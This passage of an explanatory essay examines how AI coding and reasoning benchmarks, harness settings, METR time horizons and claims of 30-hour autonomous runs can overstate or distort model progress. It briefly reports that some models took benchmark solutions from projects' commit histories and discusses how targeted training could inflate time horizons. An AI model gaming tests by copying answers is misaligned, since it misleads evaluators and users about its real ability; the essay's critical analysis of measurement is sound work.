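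At least part of the rise may still have been real, since most of the 500 problems had no known fault and horizons on METR's mostly secret tasks grew quickly over the same period. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a project would accept the change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the share of models' changes that project maintainers accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, so it stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

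### SWE-bench Pro and its broken tasks

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built SWE-bench Pro to be harder. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found fewer leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark.

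OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audits the whole set and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is a narrower category than "broken", so the two results don't conflict.

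A task can be "broken" in ways that either lower or raise a model's score. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions make good work fail, while tests that check too little let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. By either count, roughly a quarter of all tasks have a main fault that makes good work fail. It should therefore be difficult for a model with no inside knowledge to score much above 76%, yet the best model scored 80.3%.

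Copying may explain part of the excess. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of all changes to the code. Epoch prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the original report and cutting off the agent's internet access.

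Faulty tests alone can't explain a rise of 57 percentage points, because the tests were just as faulty at the start. The rise also amounts to about 417 tasks, and the engineers called only 249 broken, so they had found no serious fault in at least 168 of the newly solved tasks. Copying could have helped with those too, but unless it was very widespread, much of the improvement was real.

### ARC-AGI: puzzles, then games

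François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can pick up an unfamiliar skill, and the nonprofit ARC Prize runs it. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The model must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first version and about five minutes on one from the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public. Between two and ten people tried each one, so this shows that the puzzles are solvable without training, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

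Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose very quickly from 3.0% in May 2025. By that December, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score that ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model, 37.6%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, gives 95.0%. Two months later ARC Prize listed a successor, GPT-6.2, at 95.8%, and the best models from Google and Anthropic at 94.2% and 93.8%, so the test no longer separates the leading companies.

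Memorised answers are less likely to explain the ARC-AGI scores than the SWE-bench scores, because ARC Prize tests the models on unpublished puzzles. Companies can still train models on similar puzzles, but the models did learn to solve new puzzles of a kind they had failed to solve about a year earlier.

In ARC-AGI-3, the third version, released in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so it is not an ordinary accuracy score. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester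 would score 48%.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI staff read some of its attempts to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a list of past moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and in long games it could see less and less of its early play.

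OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising older messages instead of deleting them, which it calls compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. He admits that companies using different settings may not compete on equal terms.

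ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September and published the results on the same day in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model remembers only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. These are the scores on the unpublished games, for each setting of how much the model reasons:

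| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best run in the second harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the first.

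Many news stories, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a large gain that ARC Prize treats as real progress. The other 37 points are the difference between Astra's own scores in the two harnesses, so they can't represent an improvement in the model.

They aren't gaming either, because the Standard harness had kept the score below what OpenAI's customers could get from the same model. A harness written specially for these games would be harder to defend. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists systems of that kind, including Tycho, whose makers report 100% on the public games. For its own tests, ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard result, which lets readers compare models under equal conditions, and the other result, which is closer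 to how people use them.

By November 2026, about eight months after ARC-AGI-3's release, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These scores left little room to measure further improvement.

### Do time horizons shift with the harness?

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. METR estimates time horizons from the same kind of pass/fail results, so a change of harness would probably move its estimates too.

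METR checked this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026), which compares its two standard in-house harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, with those that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers and have tuned for their own models. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions at each step, other copies rate them, and the agent carries out the best. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe.

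The commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than ReAct and Triframe. To judge how much of any difference could be due to chance, METR recalculated the horizons from many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests it was worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it had run out, but the horizon barely changed.

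METR's reading of the runs suggests this is because programmers usually watch Claude Code and Codex and answer their questions, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes stuck to a four-step plan and noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor.

METR's horizons didn't shift as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did, but METR's test was less severe. It compared harnesses designed for long tasks and didn't try anything like discarding a model's reasoning after every action, which would surely also hurt performance on an eight-hour programming task. METR had also measured each model with whichever of its own harnesses seemed to suit that model better in preliminary runs.

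The comparison could easily have missed an effect as large as Epoch's. At the average slope for METR's original tasks, doubling a model's horizon raises its success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to about 65%, so a harness that adds 15 percentage points there would double the horizon. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, so even a doubling could be hard to detect. METR's result is good evidence against a very large harness effect on these two models, but weaker evidence against one as large as Epoch found.

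METR left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of its 2026 retests partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the harness (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The earliest and latest points on the chart therefore differ in the harness as well as the model, which raises a further doubt about the long trend.

### What a change of unit would fix

The main defect of a percentage score is that it isn't tied to a scale of difficulty. Over partly overlapping months, the best score rose by six points on SWE-bench Verified and by 57 on SWE-bench Pro, but those numbers don't show which was the greater advance. On ARC Prize's November list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, although the two tests come from the same designers and share a name. Good data on how long tasks take humans can help, as Kwa and colleagues found when they put SWE-bench Verified on METR's scale.

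ARC-AGI shows how poorly human completion times can predict model success. In spring 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to one and a half hours on METR's tasks, for which METR's formula predicts a success rate of about 90% on five-minute tasks. On ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which take people about that long, the score was 3.0%. METR never claimed that a horizon for software work applies to visual puzzles, and Barnes would call these puzzles outliers, chosen because models failed them. But human time is much less useful as a common unit if it predicts success only within one kind of task.

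Scores hit a ceiling more because the tasks are too easy than because the scores are percentages. Suppose every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person five minutes. METR's formula, with the average slope, then converts a score of 95% into a horizon of about two and a half hours, and a score of 98% into more than seven hours. A difference of three points, which might be only a handful of puzzles, nearly triples the horizon. Converting the score to hours doesn't make an easy test informative again, so testers still need longer or harder tasks. If they measure task length, they can add those tasks and keep the old scale, whereas the makers of ARC-AGI had to start again with scores near zero.

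Faulty tests distort time horizons as well as accuracy scores. If a task suite were as faulty as SWE-bench Pro, with tests that reject correct work on 30% of tasks at every length, a model would have to solve about 71% of the sound tasks of a given length to pass half of all tasks of that length. Its measured 50% horizon, the length at which it passes half the tasks, would be about a third of the proper value. It would have no 80% horizon, since it could never pass more than 70% of tasks. The doubling time would stay the same as long as the faults were spread evenly. If they were more common among long tasks, which are harder to specify and check, progress would look slower than it was.

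Leaked answers also raise both task-length and accuracy scores. The usual defence is to keep tasks secret, but that makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Anyone could check the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and both OpenAI and an independent critic did. Most of METR's tasks are not public, so outsiders have to rely on METR to find the errors.

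## Claims that an agent worked for thirty hours unattended

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, headlines said the model could work for 30 hours on its own. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's first estimate of the model's 50% time horizon as 113 minutes, though METR's later figures were somewhat higher. The 30 hours and the 113 minutes are compatible because the former is the agent's running time and the latter is human working time.

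An agent's running time is easy to confuse with its time horizon because the terms are similar. In Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025), Scott White, a product lead at Anthropic, says Claude is becoming an agent that can work for "extended time horizons", by which he evidently means long running times.

### What Anthropic reported and what it left out

In one sentence of *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic reports that it has observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The announcement also quotes a customer who credits the model with more than 30 hours of autonomous coding. The best-known details came through the press. Field reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* that, according to Anthropic, the model built a chat application like Slack or Teams, wrote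 about 11,000 lines of code, and stopped only when it finished.

Anthropic left out most of what a reader would need to judge the feat. It didn't say how many such runs it had started, how well the application worked, what the run cost, or how long a programmer would have needed for the same job. It is also unclear how much help the model had. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, reports "minimal oversight", which could mean anything from an occasional glance to a few timely corrections. By late 2026, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which also covers AI risk, was making the firmer claim that an entire application had been built "with no human stepping in", and was using it to show how far AI had come in two years.

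Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked the thirty-hour figure. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is designed to tackle coding tasks* traces it to the company's internal tests, and the news report *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* says the company gave no specifics about the tasks. The customer's remark is outside testimony, but Anthropic chose it and it includes no details.

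Eleven thousand lines in 30 hours is about six lines a minute. A language model can write much faster than that, so most of the time must have gone on something other than writing the final code. The published figures don't show whether the model was testing and rewriting its work, repeating steps without making progress, or waiting for slow commands to finish.

The missing number of attempts matters a great deal, because a model that usually fails at such work can still finish one application. Suppose the application would have taken a skilled person 30 hours. With a 113-minute horizon and the average slope, METR's formula gives the model about an 8% chance of completing a task of that length, so eight independent attempts would give it about an even chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide, since the formula is unreliable so far above the horizon and repeated attempts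 at the same task aren't independent.

News reports generally compared the 30 hours with seven hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. The evidence for the seven-hour figure was even weaker. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Anthropic had passed on a remark by a manager at Rakuten, a shopping rewards company, that Opus 4 had coded by itself for "nearly seven hours" on a complex project. By September, reports were treating this one customer's anecdote as the most Opus 4 could do. But Anthropic had also mentioned Claude 4 models playing Pokémon for more than 24 hours, and 30 hours is a modest gain over that.

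Taken at face value, the rise from seven hours to 30 in about four months implies that running time was doubling every two months. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from 80 minutes for Opus 4 to 113 for Sonnet 4.5, a rate that would double it in over eight months. Each comparison uses only two points, too few to establish a trend, and METR's error bars are wide. Still, treating the company's running times as time horizons would have made progress seem about four times as fast as METR's estimates for these models implied.

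### Two agents and one eight-hour task

A programming task might take a skilled person eight hours, agent A 20 minutes and agent B 10 hours, with both agents' programs passing the same tests. METR would credit each agent with a success on an eight-hour task, so the result would affect their time horizons in the same way. If running time were the measure of capability, B would score 30 times as high as A. An employer would prefer A, which is 24 times as fast as the person, while B takes two hours longer.

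B could have run for 10 hours without being more capable than A. It might be the same model on slower hardware, producing text at a thirtieth of the speed. It might have needed 30 attempts of 20 minutes each, or finished in 20 minutes and then spent nine hours and 40 minutes rerunning tests that had already passed. An agent that worked for 30 hours and delivered a broken program would rank above both A and B on running time, which doesn't depend on success. Accuracy scores and time horizons do depend on success, though they can be inflated in other ways.

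In response to Anthropic's claim, the commenter in tdko's thread wrote that any model from GPT-3 onwards would "work continuously" for 30 hours if someone slowed its output enough. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but ordinary commercial settings also change a model's speed considerably. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast as the normal mode. If agent B spent all its time producing text, a similar setting would cut its running time from 10 hours to four.

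A more capable model may also finish sooner. METR says agents are fast partly because they take fewer actions than people, since they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. A model that improves in these ways will spend less time on the same task. An agent also finishes in fewer hours when it divides the work among several copies of itself running at once. METR doesn't publish how long agents take on its tasks because the times vary so much with the setup and the company running the model.

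Staying on course for 30 hours would still be a real achievement if the result was good, because agents used to lose track of the task after a while as their errors piled up and their limited working memory filled. Longer runs can also produce better work. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a harness that divides the job among three agents: one plans the application, one builds it and one evaluates the result. Given a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games, a single agent produced something in 20 minutes for $9, but the games didn't work properly. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and its games were playable.

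A different harness multiplied the running time by 18, and comparing the two programs shows that the extra hours were worthwhile in this case. If Anthropic had published only the six-hour running time, nobody could have told whether the agent had spent most of that time stuck.

### How long people actually leave an agent alone

By 2026 Anthropic's staff were describing even longer runs. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, which hosts conferences for software developers, one of them recalled that Claude Code's runs had grown from about 20 minutes to days. Such accounts describe what the most ambitious users achieve. The best evidence on ordinary use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with its models.

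The researchers measured the length of "turns" in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

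Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the very start of that period, so around the time people were reading about a 30-hour run, 99.9% of turns ended within 25 minutes. These figures show that such a run was unusual, but they don't refute the claim. Among a million turns, a thousand would be longer than the 99.9th percentile, and some of those could be very long. The figures also cover only interactive sessions, so they would miss an agent that another program starts with nobody at the keyboard.

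Running time also depends on much besides the model. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that users were learning to trust the tool and that the product was improving. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, though the models hadn't got worse. Anthropic tentatively explains this by saying that the number of users doubled by mid-February and that people returned from hobby projects over the holidays to more tightly defined tasks at work.

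Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The smooth rise in turn length supports this, because users managed longer turns without waiting for a better model. The comparison with METR's estimate is weaker support. Anthropic compares Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th percentile turn length of about 42 minutes, while warning that the two aren't directly comparable. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, which would fit METR's "several times faster", it does about five hours of human work in 42 minutes. The longest turns may therefore have already been close to the model's horizon. Typical turns were far below it, but many were probably small requests that needed no more than a minute.

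### What running time is good for

Usage data can show whether people are willing to leave an agent alone. Time horizons can't, because they come from tests in which nobody is there to help or interfere. New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Some of the increase may reflect people getting round to changing the default settings, but it would be odd for them to switch off manual approval if the agent kept making mistakes.

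Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Someone may therefore have been watching throughout a long turn, so a turn described as "autonomous" was not necessarily unattended.

Usage data are somewhat harder to inflate than a single demonstration, because users are spending their own time. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 17% had occurred because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. A company that made its agent run longer than necessary would presumably see more of these interruptions.

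A developer could lengthen turns by training the agent to ask fewer questions. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Some of those questions were surely unnecessary, but others must have prevented hours of work on the wrong thing. An agent that guessed instead would run longer but might leave its users worse off.

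Counting interventions avoids some of these problems. From August to December 2025, the average number of times that Anthropic's employees had to intervene in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are more informative than the length of a turn because they cover both how independently the agent worked and whether it succeeded, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Fewer interventions may not mean less work for people, however. Kwa points out in his note for METR that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. If each of the 3.3 interventions took about 64% longer than before, the employees would have spent just as much time intervening in each session.

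A running time is evidence of ability only if the company also reports what the agent achieved, who checked it, and how long a skilled person would have needed. It also has to report how many runs it started, including those it abandoned, and how many succeeded. The number of human interventions and the total time people spent on them would show whether the agent was working alone. The harness, the speed setting, the cost and the share of time spent waiting would let readers tell whether a run took long because the task was hard or because the system was slow. Anthropic could have supplied most of this for its chat application in a paragraph, and publishing the code would have let outsiders judge its quality.

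The most important other details for usage figures are a definition of where a turn begins and ends, the whole distribution of turn lengths rather than only the longest, and any change in who was using the product. Anthropic's study supplies much of this but largely lacks a link between the length of a turn and the value of the work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, by a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, tries to provide that link by matching records of Claude Code sessions with the same teams' activity on GitHub, where programmers store and review code. It groups turns into whole sessions because a finished change to a program often takes more than one turn.

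## A critic's account of how training could raise a time horizon

Slowing an agent down lengthens its running time, but raising its time horizon is harder because the agent has to pass more tasks. In December 2025, the AI researcher Shashwat Goel argued in *How to game the METR plot* that a company could raise the time horizon by training on the right material, and might do so unintentionally.

Goel thinks time horizons are a better guide to automation than accuracy scores, and he has published research on long tasks himself. But he objects that people were basing forecasts, research priorities and probably investments on a figure that depended on very few tasks.

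### Fourteen tasks on a published list

METR's time horizon estimates for the best models rose from about one hour to nearly five during 2025. Goel found only 14 tasks in METR's data that take people between one and four hours, the range of the best models' time horizons for most of that year. Eight take one to two hours and six take two to four.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR first put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. Goel attributes this to the model's failure on all six longer tasks, which made the fitted curve drop too early. Most of the six were capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking because the skill is dangerous. If he is right, the horizon was low partly because Anthropic left hacking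 material out of the training data, and a company that included it would get a higher horizon.

METR withholds the text of most tasks, so a company can't train on them directly. But the paper that introduced HCAST, the collection from which METR took most of its longer tasks, has an appendix that describes every task in order of length. Goel couldn't tell exactly which 14 METR had used, but there are few candidates, and most are hacking contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could generate practice problems on these topics, or buy them from firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Surge.

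Companies have commercial reasons to want models that can write machine-learning code, and Goel notes that OpenAI openly aimed for these skills in its Codex models. He doesn't accuse anyone of training for them to look good on METR's chart, but a company could raise its models' horizon this way by accident. Readers who took the horizon as a measure of software work in general would then overestimate the models.

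The 14 tasks cover two doublings, from one hour to two and from two to four, so a model would double its horizon by passing only about seven more of them. Horizons on METR's original tasks had doubled every 165 days since 2023, so a company that taught its model to pass seven more tasks of this length would appear to be over five months ahead. Goel writes that even one or two extra passes would raise the horizon significantly. By this rough count, each extra pass raises it by about 10%, which could change the order of two close competitors but is small compared with METR's error bars.

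### Working out a horizon from accuracy alone

Goel also argues that the horizon may add little information beyond accuracy. He calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy on HCAST, ignoring which tasks it had passed and assuming the same slope for every model. These horizons still formed a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a suite's tasks range from 1 minute to 16 hours (960 minutes), with lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there are as many tasks between one and two minutes as between four and eight hours. Suppose also that a model passes every task shorter than its horizon *h* and fails every longer one.

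The model's accuracy is the share of tasks shorter than *h*. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1 minute to *h* minutes is ln *h* − ln 1, which is just ln *h*, and the distance from 1 minute to 960 is ln 960. Therefore:

accuracy = ln h / ln 960

Solving for the horizon gives *h* = 960^accuracy. A model that scores 60% has a horizon of about 62 minutes, and one that scores 70% has a horizon of about 122 minutes. Ten more percentage points double the horizon because the range from 1 minute to 960 minutes spans almost ten doublings, and each contains about a tenth of the tasks.

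Real models fail some tasks shorter than their horizon and pass some longer ones, which the simple formula ignores. This makes little difference in the middle of the range, because METR's curve is symmetrical around the horizon and the two effects roughly cancel out. With the average slope for METR's original tasks, a model with a 62-minute horizon would score 59% instead of the 60% that the formula predicts. Near the top of the range, the suite has too few longer tasks to offset the failures on shorter ones. A model with an eight-hour horizon would score about 83% instead of the predicted 90%.

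The table compares the formula's results for the HCAST accuracies that Kwa and colleagues report with METR's estimates, which come from the full method and all three task collections.

| Model | HCAST accuracy | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23% | 4.9 min | 5.4 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25% | 5.6 min | 6.4 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 38% | 14 min | 18 min |
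| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 46% | 24 min | 29 min |
| o1 | 54% | 41 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 54 min | 56 min |
| o3 | 65% | 87 min | 94 min |

A one-line formula gives a time horizon within about 25% of METR's estimate for every model. From GPT-4 to o3, the formula gives 18-fold growth, compared with 17-fold in METR's estimates. Its results are lower than METR's for the weaker models, probably because HCAST has few tasks shorter than four minutes. The close match for the stronger models is partly luck, because it depends on the choice of 16 hours as the upper limit. HCAST's longest tasks take 30 hours, and with that limit the formula would give o1 a horizon of 57 minutes, though a ten-point gain would still roughly double the horizon.

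METR had published a more careful version of the same shortcut five months before Goel's post. When METR tried the shortcut on its own tasks, the results were always within a factor of two of the full method's and usually within 25%.

So Goel is right that a horizon is largely an accuracy score on another scale. But that scale adds information about how long the tasks take humans, which accuracy alone doesn't include. On a suite whose tasks ran only from 10 minutes to 160, ten more percentage points of accuracy would lengthen the horizon by about a third instead of doubling it.

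The shortcut also depends on models doing worse at longer tasks. As Goel says, it would give the same answer for a model that failed the short tasks and passed the long ones. METR's full calculation would give a different answer, because it fits a slope to each model's results, and that model's success rate would rise with task length.

### Is a doubling really a doubling?

Progress looks much faster when measured by time horizon than by accuracy. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* gave accuracy scores on METR's combined suite of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. A sceptic could say that a year of enormous spending had produced a gain of nine points. METR's first estimates of the same models' time horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, roughly a tripling. The commenter doubted that the best models had become three times as capable in a year, or that a person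 who passed 75% of the tasks would be three times as good an engineer as one who passed 65%.

A METR researcher guessed in reply that doubling the horizon might speed up a user's work by only about 1.2 times on tasks much longer than the horizon, which most real tasks still are. The researcher defended the logarithmic scale on the grounds that a complex task usually consists of several simpler ones, each made up of several even simpler ones, so the time needed multiplies with each level of complexity. This is a reasonable argument for the scale, but it gives no reason to think that usefulness grows in proportion to hours.

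### Does METR's curve create the trend?

Goel suspected that METR's logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. He expressed the least confidence in this part of his argument, and it fared worst in the comments on his post.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curves with straight lines and still found exponential growth, although some of the lines fitted very badly and the error bars became huge. Another commenter had estimated the success rate at each length mainly from tasks of similar length, instead of fitting one curve to all lengths. Each interval for the time horizon included every length at which the true success rate could plausibly be 50%. These intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because tasks of very different lengths no longer helped to locate the horizon, but the trend was similar. In what appears to be Goel's reply,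 he says he is coming to think the logistic fit doesn't matter.

The METR employee's explanation for the trend agrees with the formula above. The horizon doubled at a roughly steady rate because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' accuracy rose at a roughly steady rate. Continuing the trend depends on when models improve, which Goel left out in arguing that a model need only solve one more task than its predecessor. If accuracy had risen by 20 points in one year, 10 in the next and 5 in the third, the trend line would have bent, because the horizon would have grown fourfold, then twofold, then by about 40%.

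Goel also doubted that success falls steadily with task length if METR's very short questions are left out. A commenter, with help from Claude, repeated the analysis without those questions. Each doubling of length lowered the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points, close to the original 7.2, but length explained only about half of the variation in success between tasks, down from 83%.

Some of that drop was bound to happen. One of METR's researchers pointed out that if every task took 47 minutes, length couldn't explain any of the variation, and METR had written the short questions partly to get a wider range of lengths. Even so, something other than length has to account for the other half of the variation among the longer tasks. The type of task is an obvious candidate, and a company can choose which types to train on.

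### What the error bars leave out

Several people answered Goel by pointing to METR's published error bars, which are very wide for the best models. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks, so they already reflect how few long tasks there are. One commenter thought it unfair to blame METR when others read too much into the chart's latest point despite the error bars.

METR also added tasks in January 2026 to address the shortage. With those tasks included, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

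Error bars of this kind can't reveal the effect of targeted training, however. Resampling shows how much the horizon might have varied if METR had drawn other tasks of the same kinds. A model trained heavily on hacking contests would do well at them in almost any such draw, so the whole interval would move up along with the estimate.

Targeted training could also affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because an unusually hard or easy set of tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction. But if companies trained more heavily on these topics each year, newer models would benefit most, and the slope would be too steep.

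Goel and METR's staff hold similar views on this point. A researcher who worked on the original paper disagreed with parts of the post but ranked the limited number and variety of tasks near the top of a list of reasons people overrate time horizons. Goel seems to have accepted that the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities is a bigger risk than the choice of curve.

### METR's comparison of public and private tasks

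In March 2026 METR recalculated its horizons without the tasks that have public instructions and solutions. It left out one of the 66 very short questions, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, or about 15% of the suite. If models had learned the answers to these tasks, as they had for some SWE-bench problems, their recalculated horizons should be lower.

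Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, sometimes upwards. The 80% horizons changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse. The big exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of Claude Opus 4.6's advantage over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had not passed every time, its average success rate was 25%, compared with about 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of these tasks, turning GPT-2 into a good chatbot, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed it every time.

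When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's simple checks also found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench material. The RE-Bench tasks all involve optimising something, such as a program's speed or a model's error rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also particularly good at optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests. The scores appear legitimate to METR, which suspects that the drop simply shows how far a handful of tasks can move a horizon.

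This reading is plausible. If a model nearly always passes five of the suite's 31 longest tasks, removing those five will lower its horizon, even if it passed them honestly. On the private tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 still had a longer horizon than the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5 in January. But the choice of tasks changed Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by about three quarters of a doubling, or roughly three months of progress at the pace METR had measured since 2023 on the revised suite.

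Anthropic's statement, which outsiders can't verify, covers METR's tasks but not practice problems of the same type. A model that had practised a lot of optimisation would also do well on RE-Bench and on Anthropic's similar tests, even if it had never seen METR's tasks. METR's result therefore fits Goel's account about as well as it fits METR's own.

METR's comparison tested for leaked answers, and it couldn't have detected what Goel describes. The published HCAST list gives the topics of both the private and public tasks. If a company trained its model on hacking contests, the model would improve at both METR's private and public contests, so leaving out the public ones would make little difference.

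### Signs that it has happened

Goel shows that a company could raise its model's time horizon with targeted training, but he offers no direct evidence that any company has. The available evidence comes mostly from METR and is mixed.

Kwa and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 did much better than GPT-4 and its contemporaries in areas including training machine-learning models, reverse-engineering compiled programs and capture-the-flag contests. These three areas largely match the topics that Goel thinks companies are training for. But the same pattern could appear without targeted training if the models had simply become better programmers.

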